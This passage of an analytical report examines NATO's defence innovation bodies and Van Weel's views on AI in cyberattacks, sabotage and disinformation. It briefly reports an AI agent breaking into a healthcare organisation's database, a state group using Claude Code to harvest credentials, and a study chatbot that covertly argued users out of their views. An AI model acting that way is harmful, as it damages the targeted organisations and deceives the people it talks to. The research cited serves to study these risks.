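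Van Weel's most speculative remarks were about biotechnology. He described to Sifted some "out-of-the-box ideas" for human enhancement: senses that would let soldiers communicate without radio, eyes with built-in night vision, and the strength to carry much larger loads. He said China was "actually looking at genetic features of intelligence or aggression". He added that it could be a scary world, but it was "going to happen because technology will develop".

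The article contains no evidence for the claim about China, and the claim of inevitability is doubtful. In 2019 a Chinese court jailed the scientist He Jiankui, who had edited the genes of embryos that became babies, so even China punishes some work of this kind. Van Weel then asked a better question, which was whether states can regulate the technology.

### Ten years to decide

Van Weel thought procurement was a large part of the problem. He told Hawser that fighter jets, frigates and tanks take around 10 years to decide on and another 10 to 15 to roll out, and then have to last 25 to 40 years. His estimates are rough, since he spoke in the same interview of companies waiting 16 years for a contract.

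Together they come to between 45 and 65 years, so a ship that a ministry starts discussing in 2026 could still be in service in 2071, or even 2091. He compared this with the drones in Ukraine, which an army has to "procure today, use tomorrow, and then throw away in six months". An army would go through twenty generations of such drones in the time the ministry took to decide on the ship.

Van Weel wanted armed forces to keep their ships and tanks but also buy short-lived equipment. His most concrete proposal was that governments stop filling their defence budgets "to the brim for the next 15 years", because a full budget leaves no money for drones developed after the budget is set. He cited Afghanistan as a precedent, where armed forces had adapted quickly to roadside bombs.

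The comparison fits the frigate's software much better than the ship itself, which has to survive decades at sea. A navy will have to replace that software many times during the ship's life, so AI is awkward to buy for a ministry used to buying a finished product once.

### From "bold ideas" to two smaller bodies

On 1 March 2021 an advisory group of outside experts proposed a new research agency and a new investment bank. The agency, modelled on DARPA, would invest in breakthrough projects and coordinate NATO's innovation work. The bank would provide grants, prizes and seed capital, run a venture fund, and own shares and intellectual property. Van Weel called these "bold ideas" and told C4ISRNET that NATO would take them into account, along with its existing structures and the wishes of its 30 members.

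Leaders approved something more modest on 14 June. DIANA supports companies but is not equivalent to DARPA, and the NATO Innovation Fund resembles only the venture arm of the proposed bank. Van Weel presented both to reporters eight days later. Tigner reported in *NATO countries to finance disruptive technologies with EUR70 million-a-year fund* that officials expected the fund to have €70 million a year. That comes to €1.05 billion over the fund's 15-year life, so the later headline figure of €1 billion reflected the same plan rather than an increase.

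Van Weel explained DIANA's workings in NCI Agency's *NITECH* (2023), the magazine of NATO's communications and technology agency, and the NATO Innovation Fund's *The only fund built for the Alliance* sets out its own. The main differences are these:

| | DIANA | NATO Innovation Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | All Allies, each through whichever ministry it chooses | The Allies that opt in, now 25 |
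| Who decides | NATO employees, under a board of directors | The fund's own managers, independently of NATO |
| What a company receives | A grant, mentoring, and access to test centres and military users; it gives up no shares | Usually €3–15 million at first, in exchange for shares, with more possible later |
| How its product reaches soldiers | The company must win a contract, usually from a national ministry | The same, with the fund's staff making introductions |

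Van Weel ran DIANA as interim managing director for almost a year, until he handed over to Deeph Chana, a professor at Imperial College London, on 31 March 2023. DIANA sets a problem and leaves the technology open, whereas in normal procurement an army specifies the system it wants and a contractor builds it. Van Weel's example was how two submarines more than 100 kilometres apart could communicate underwater. A company that has never thought of itself as a defence supplier may have an answer, and can then test it with military users and fix what fails.

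After that, a company might raise money from the fund, win a NATO contract or sell itself to an established contractor. A company could also go to the fund without passing through DIANA.

According to Global Venturing, NATO's head of innovation, Phillip Lockwood, also argued for the fund because risk capital was unevenly spread across the Allies and civilian companies found defence opaque. He expected the fund to favour hardware over software and to pick businesses that could succeed commercially without government grants. Those businesses would therefore need civilian buyers. Civilian sales help a company survive while a defence ministry decides whether to buy, but may also pull it away from what soldiers need.

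Neither body buys equipment for an army, so both depend on the procurement system that Van Weel was complaining about.

### Who stayed out of the fund

The United States, France and Canada joined DIANA but not the fund. Jorge Ricart attributes this mainly to a wish to avoid duplicating national programmes. Ollie Lewis, a co-founder of the British company Rebellion Defence, told Sifted that people had at first found the American absence disappointing, but that the fund would still be "jet fuel" for European defence start-ups.

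The absence of the United States from the fund probably does little harm to American companies, given how much private capital they have, but it harms the fund more. The fund invests only in companies based in participating countries, according to The Logic, and promises them access to those countries' defence ministries. That access does not extend to the Pentagon, the largest military customer in the alliance.

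Canada initially stayed out of the NATO Innovation Fund. It said in 2023 that it intended to join, and did so on 21 November 2026 as the 25th member and the first from North America, as Canada's Department of National Defence announced in *Canada to Join the NATO Innovation Fund* (2026). Dina (2026) reports in *Canada joins the NATO Innovation Fund, its 25th ally, with €64.6m* that Canada's €64.59 million takes total commitments above €1.1 billion. The United States, France, Albania, Croatia, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Slovenia remain outside the fund.

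### In the hands of warfighters?

Van Weel told Hawser that the goal was to see companies' technology "in the hands of warfighters", and that growing the companies or getting them through an accelerator was only a means to that end.

In late 2023, DIANA chose its first 44 companies to work on three areas described in Sprenger's *NATO picks first flock of startup pitches in push for fresh tech* (2023): energy resilience, undersea sensing and secure information sharing. Ten of them went on to the next stage in September 2024, according to Albon's *NATO shepherds 10 firms whose tech could help the alliance* (2024). In July 2026, DIANA took forward AI and other software from ten companies for use by Allied forces, according to Halldale Group's *NATO Selects Ten Companies for Decision Challenge*.

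It has also kept adding to the support it offers:

- In June 2026 its board approved a budget for 2027 with five new test centres in Romania, reports Dumitrescu (2026), in *Romania strengthens position in NATO’s innovation network*.
- By September it had a network to connect its companies with investors, described by Nichols (2026), in *BDC is Canada’s sole entrant in investor network for NATO defence accelerator*.
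- On 29 October it signed an agreement with Ukraine to develop and test technology together, which NATO (2026) announced.

Most of this work is still a means of getting equipment to soldiers. A company can reach the next stage of an accelerator without supplying them with anything. The agreement with Ukraine looks the most promising by Van Weel's test, because Ukrainian units can try equipment in war and reject it quickly, but it is only five weeks old.

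The NATO Innovation Fund announced its first investments in June 2024, a few weeks before Van Weel left. It backed four other venture funds and five companies, which made ground robots, AI chips, composite materials, rockets and semiconductors manufactured in space. Van Weel said in the announcement that the fund was "now starting to make a tangible difference", which was an early claim because the companies had only just received the money.

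By November 2026 the fund had made more than 30 investments and run over 100 "adoption campaigns", its term for efforts to get armed forces and other customers to use a product. It also counted €1.52 billion that other investors had put in alongside it, according to the NATO Innovation Fund's *Twenty-four NATO Allies. One mission*, though some of them might have invested anyway. The fund's own spending is less clear. Eighteen companies sent it data for 2025, according to its *Statement on principal adverse impacts of investment decisions on sustainability factors* (2026). At €3–15 million each, the fund's first investments in them would total between €54 million and €270 million, excluding any later rounds and the nine venture funds it had backed.

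Some of the companies meet Van Weel's test or come near it. Tekever's surveillance drones are deployed in Ukraine and have flown more than 50,000 operational hours. This is the best result on the fund's list, but the total doesn't separate flights before and after the fund invested, so it is unclear how much credit the fund deserves. The Royal Navy has tested quantum sensors from Aquark. The NATO Innovation Fund reported that Uplift360 won a multi-year agreement in July 2026 to produce advanced materials for Luxembourg's defence directorate. This is a military contract, but it is for materials rather than something a soldier uses directly.

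One deployment, one naval trial and one supply contract are little to show for 100 campaigns, even if the fund's highlights leave out smaller successes. It is also early to judge, because the fund estimates that deep tech takes 7 to 10 years to develop. A company that began development in 2024 with the fund's backing might not have a finished product before 2031.

The fund has also had internal trouble. By July 2025, four of its five founding partners had left within a year (Sraders and Pratty, 2025, *The €1bn NATO Innovation Fund loses another partner, hires two*). Its chairman, Klaus Hommels, stepped down that September. Sifted reported that his own firm, Lakestar, had been raising a defence fund and citing his NATO role to investors. The fund called suggestions of improper influence over its investments "categorically and demonstrably false". Fiona Murray succeeded Hommels, who became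 head of a new advisory council (NATO Innovation Fund, 2025). Ari Jónsson became president in March 2026.

The fund now has a Chief Adoption Officer, John Ridge, whose group works on the gap between start-ups and defence ministries. This change has received less notice but matters more for Van Weel's test.

The fund also commits to investing in companies guided by NATO's Principles of Responsible Use. It excludes weapons that international law prohibits, such as cluster munitions, but not autonomous weapons. Its sustainability statement includes figures for carbon emissions and women on company boards, but none for explainability or human control. The omission isn't surprising, since EU disclosure rules largely determine the indicators, but an investor with access to company boards could easily ask about both.

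### Will the Allies buy?

In August 2023, before DIANA had chosen any companies, Jorge Ricart pointed out that NATO could pick and train start-ups, but only national ministries could give most of them contracts. She thought this "remains difficult". She found the Allies increasingly willing to offer test centres and accelerators, but less willing to pay. She also worried that the richer countries would benefit most, because companies testing a finished product in those countries would be closer to the buyers.

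She compared the fund with an EU defence innovation scheme worth nearly €2 billion over seven years. The EU scheme was about four times as large per year. Two more Allies joined the fund after she wrote, which is a little better than she feared, but the sums are still small. European start-ups in defence, security and resilience raised $8.7 billion in 2025, according to the NATO Innovation Fund (2026). The fund's €1.1 billion, spread over 15 years, is about 1% of that per year. If the fund makes a difference, it will probably be by helping start-ups gain access to ministries rather than by the amount it invests.

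NATO does not seem to have replied to her publicly, but Van Weel came close to agreeing with her on contracts when he told Hawser that NATO must change its procedures. Ridge also came close in February 2026, when he said in a NATO Innovation Fund statement (2026) that "investment alone doesn't automatically translate into stronger European defence capabilities". He asked ministries to make it easier for start-ups to compete for contracts.

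The 24-month target in the plan from The Hague is the nearest thing to an official answer. It addresses the right problem, and meeting it would be far faster than the 20 to 25 years Van Weel cited from first discussion to full roll-out. But 24 months is still four times the useful life of the drones he described.

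## AI in cyberattacks, disinformation and sabotage

Hackers can download a new attack tool the day it comes out, so slow procurement hurts defenders even more in cyberspace than on the battlefield. Van Weel expected AI to change both attack and defence online.

### "The same game"

In late 2022 Van Weel told reporters that AI lets defenders scan their networks and fend off attacks automatically. He called it "the same game" for attackers, who can use algorithms and credentials to break in. He added that NATO wanted to use AI ethically but couldn't guarantee that its opponents would. Davies reported these remarks in *AI cyber attacks are a ‘critical threat’*.

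On 28 November 2023 he went further and told another group of reporters, "We will need AI to defend ourselves." According to C4ISRNET, he also described continuing Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centres and energy infrastructure. He doesn't seem to have explained why these attacks called for AI. The likely reason is that software that tries thousands of ways into a network at once will overwhelm people who check each alert by hand. That would be the same argument he made about a drone swarm attacking a city.

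NATO's cyber exercise that year simulated attacks on power grids and other infrastructure but included no AI attacks, according to Nover in *NATO’s virtual battlefield misses AI*. NATO planned to add them in 2024. The omission is odd, because Davies describes an experiment at the 2022 exercise in which participants tried to recognise an opponent's AI and to use AI themselves. The organisers may have run this experiment alongside the main scenario.

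As foreign minister in 2025, Van Weel repeated that AI makes cyberattacks easier both to prevent and to carry out. He also said that cyberattacks and cybercrime from abroad had risen exponentially in the Netherlands, but gave no figures.

### What attackers do with AI now

Three officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) wrote on 24 November that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. In *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, Johnson (2026) explains that attackers take software that security teams built to test their own defences and connect it to a cheap open model or to model access from an illegal reseller. The software looks for weaknesses in everything the target has exposed to the internet and tries to exploit them in quick succession.

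The attackers need little skill. The security company CrowdStrike described a case in which somebody asked an AI agent to find a way into the systems of a healthcare organisation in Argentina, without telling it how. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a flaw that let it send commands to a database.

States use such tools too. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use Artex, the most prominent of these tools, which was reportedly behind a breach of the European Commission in October (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). A year earlier, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude Code tool to find vulnerabilities and harvest credentials (Insurance Business, *Anthropic AI used in state backed hacking*).

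Van Weel was right about the attackers, but his conclusion that defenders need AI has less support. The NCSC officials also wrote that none of the weaknesses were new and that good security practice could prevent nearly everything they had seen. Patching a flaw stops an AI agent that relies on it just as it stops a human hacker. The comparison with drone swarms fails here because no similar fix protects a city from drones.

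This evidence is limited because the officials gave no numbers and because today's tools are noisy, so an agency will notice them more easily than a careful intruder. It may also become outdated quickly. On 1 December the agency published NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which warns that progress in frontier models changes the risks for every organisation.

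The claim that attackers and defenders face the same task is harder to support. Dave Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC and one of the three officials, argued in September that AI favours attackers for now. An attacker's software can tell whether a break-in worked, and automated tools do well with such a clear signal. A defender often can't tell whether a measure worked, and has to try it on live systems, where a bad patch can cut off a company's staff as effectively as an attack. Martin (2026) writes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that a person therefore has to weigh each step and answer for it.

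Van Weel had attributed the imbalance to ethics, worrying that opponents would have fewer scruples. Chismon's explanation applies even if both sides have the same scruples. If Chismon is right, NATO's defenders would still have to move more slowly than the attackers even if NATO dropped all six of its AI principles.

Software makers are a partial exception. They can test a fix before they release it, and the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, says AI helps people find and fix flaws faster than ever. The developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet, fixed more than a thousand flaws in one month, as Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*. Van Weel's symmetry holds better for the people who write software than for the hospitals and ministries that run it, and a fix protects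 those organisations only after somebody installs it.

### Soldiers on the network in peacetime

Van Weel's proposals for cyber defence drew more on Ukraine's experience than on AI. "Preparation helps," he said in a late 2022 interview in Decode39's *Top NATO cyber official details how Allies help Ukraine in cyberspace*. He said Ukraine was well prepared because NATO and others had helped it with cyber defence since 2014. Once a cyber war breaks out, he said, a country is too busy recovering its networks to prepare.

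He also pointed to private companies such as Microsoft, which had kept Ukraine's data safe, and Starlink, whose satellites had kept the country's communications running. Companies often see malware that governments miss, while governments hold secrets that they can't simply pass on, so he wanted a way for each to share what it could. He added that allies should be ready to help each other and could do much of this remotely.

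In May 2023, van Weel presented plans that built on these lessons at CyCon, a cyber conflict conference in Tallinn. The Record's *NATO* (2023) reports that he expected the Allies to recognise cyberspace as "a permanently contested environment", give military cyber defenders a stronger role in peacetime and bring in companies' expertise permanently.

The idea of permanent contest was already NATO policy. In his foreword to *Cyberspace Strategic Outlook 2030* (2022), published by the NATO-accredited research centre CCDCOE, van Weel wrote that the Allies had acknowledged it in 2021. The peacetime role for soldiers was the bigger change. He said that in most countries the armed forces get involved only in a crisis, and he warned against counting on "some kind of magic handover" to people who had missed the lead-up.

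Van Weel has a good point, because nobody has time to learn a power company's network once it fails. But the company owns the network, and a civilian agency usually oversees its security. He left unclear who would give soldiers access before a crisis and what they would be allowed to do.

Leaders adopted most of the package at the Vilnius summit that July. According to their communiqué, they endorsed a new cyber defence concept that links NATO's political, military and technical work and provides for civil-military cooperation in peacetime, crisis and conflict. They added new national goals to the Cyber Defence Pledge, a 2016 promise to improve national defences. They also launched the Virtual Cyber Incident Support Capability, through which Allies help a member recover from a serious attack.

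Before the summit, Christian-Marc Lifländer, who headed NATO's section for cyber and hybrid policy, had described the new goals as "almost minimum requirements", with a way for each Ally to measure its progress. He thought industry had been essential in Ukraine but that the arrangement there might not be sustainable or work on a larger scale, according to The Record's *NATO’s Christian-Marc Lifländer on how the alliance can take a ‘proactive’ cyber*. Van Weel had spoken of bringing in industry permanently, but the leaders' communiqué only provides for engaging with companies where appropriate.

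At the Washington summit a year later, leaders agreed to set up the NATO Integrated Cyber Defence Centre at the alliance's military headquarters in Mons, Belgium. It is meant to bring civilian and military staff together with industry experts in peacetime, so it comes closest to what Van Weel described in Tallinn. But its main job is to protect NATO's networks and keep commanders informed, and each government still decides whether its own soldiers may work on a power company's network.

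### When a cyberattack could trigger Article 5

Under Article 5 of the North Atlantic Treaty, an armed attack on one Ally counts as an attack on all. Cyber defence has been part of this collective defence since 2014. The Allies have said since 2016 that hybrid actions could also lead them to invoke the article, according to NATO's *Countering hybrid threats*.

In 2021 the Allies added that a series of smaller cyberattacks might together amount to an armed attack. Van Weel explained why in his foreword for CCDCOE, writing that a long campaign of low-impact attacks by one actor can be as destructive as a single large one. Without this rule, an attacker could keep doing damage through attacks that were each too small to count as an armed attack. The rule also makes attribution more important, because the Allies would have to show that the same actor was behind the whole series.

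The Allies have never published a threshold and decide case by case, by consensus. Piret Pernik, who edited the volume, writes that NATO also keeps secret what would trigger an offensive cyber response, so that attackers stay unsure of the risk. An attacker who knew the exact trigger could stop just short of it. But Pernik doubts that 30 Allies could agree fast enough for such a response to be meaningful. NATO has no offensive cyber weapons of its own and would have to rely on those that individual Allies volunteered.

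Albania came closest to testing Article 5 in this way when its government considered invoking it after an Iranian cyberattack in 2022, but decided against it. Even if Albania had invoked it and the other Allies had agreed, the treaty requires each Ally to take only the action "it deems necessary", which could mean sending technicians or imposing sanctions.

### Cables, pipelines and deniability

Most sabotage falls well short of an armed attack. Van Weel told Hawser in May 2024 that NATO would not retaliate in kind against Russia's hybrid campaigns "because that's not what democracies do". He wanted instead to expose the culprits, make infrastructure harder to disable and detect attacks earlier.

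Attackers are hardest to expose under water, where it may be unclear who damaged a cable, or even whether anything has happened. Van Weel wanted companies and governments to pool their information and take away the attacker's "plausible deniability". He cited the Allies' public accusation that Russia had attacked German and Czech political parties. At CyCon a year earlier, he had said that NATO should "move beyond naming and shaming" over isolated incidents and make clear which norms the attacker had broken. Specifying the norms is an improvement, but a government already under heavy sanctions may not mind a more precise accusation.

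Lifländer thought the Allies often did much less than the law allowed, and told The Record that "we are kind of deterred by ourselves." Van Weel's position leaves room for other penalties, and in 2022 he wrote about penalizing those who harm the alliance. He didn't tell Hawser what those penalties should be.

A case in the Baltic has since shown how little identifying a ship can help. On 25 December 2024 the tanker *Eagle S*, which was carrying Russian oil, dragged its anchor across the seabed and damaged a power cable between Finland and Estonia, along with several data cables. The Finnish authorities boarded the ship within a day. In October 2025 a Helsinki court dismissed the case against three of its officers because the damage had happened outside Finnish territorial waters. Identifying the ship also didn't establish that any government had ordered the damage.

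Resilience is the strongest part of Van Weel's approach because it doesn't depend on finding a culprit. His example was a new wind farm in the North Sea, which perhaps shouldn't send all its electricity through one cable. A second cable helps equally whether a saboteur or a careless captain damages the first. It would also be expensive, and he didn't say who should pay for it.

He suggested putting sensors on pipelines to detect sabotage, and asked whether AI could use open-source data to automatically spot strange behaviour around infrastructure. The Joint Expeditionary Force, a British-led group of ten northern European Allies, soon tried something similar. In January 2025 it activated Nordic Warden, which uses AI to rate the risk from ships near undersea cables. The system relies partly on the position signals that ships broadcast. NATO began its own Baltic patrols that month with ships,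 aircraft and naval drones.

False alarms are the main difficulty. Suppose 2,000 ships are at sea, one of them is about to cut a cable, and the software wrongly flags 1% of the innocent ones. The navy gets about 20 false alarms for one real threat, and on most days there is no real threat. Such a system can still help a patrol decide where to look first. It can't show intent, and a ship that switches off its signal or broadcasts a false position is harder to follow.

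NATO created a Special Coordinator for Hybrid Threats in 2025. It says the country under attack still has the main responsibility for responding, which makes national law important. Van Weel was justice minister when the Netherlands widened its espionage offences in May 2025 to cover more than the theft of state secrets, and raised the penalties for hacking on behalf of a foreign government. His predecessor had introduced the bill.

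### Can AI disinformation change minds?

Van Weel said little in public about AI-made disinformation while he was at NATO. He spoke to Hawser about Russian disinformation without connecting it to AI, although the Allies included AI-enabled information operations in the revised strategy that July. As minister, he warned in Eindhoven that AI was interfering in elections and creating "a relentless stream of fake news and disinformation".

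AI can persuade people who agree to talk to it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated it again. In the first experiment, AI moved them about 13 points, compared with 8 for elite debaters, who had researched the issues in advance and could win cash bonuses. In the last, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a control group, AI increased the average gift by about 21p and professional canvassers by about 7p.

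AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 and took a minute and a half. When the researchers held AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones, and participants were poor at telling which claims were false. This is the most worrying result for disinformation, since it suggests that a propagandist loses little by lying.

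When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, AI's effect on those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable.

Covert AI persuasion had far less effect than open persuasion in one experiment. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard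 deviations, or 21 points.

The covert chatbot is the closer model for a hostile state that has gained influence over a popular AI service, and its small effect is reassuring. But neither team studied a state disinformation campaign, which can flood social media with fake accounts and forged videos and reach people who never agreed to a conversation. It may also aim to make them distrust elections or each other without changing their views on policy. The experiments measured policy opinions and small donations, so they can't show whether AI makes such campaigns more effective.

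Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is still no evidence of AI persuasion working outside studies, even though every political campaign and intelligence agency can use it. This is a good reason to doubt the most alarming predictions, but it is weaker evidence about covert operations, because their organisers try to hide them. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that some covert operations already use AI to hold conversations with the public. It is not known whether these operations change many minds, and Van Weel cited no election in which they had.
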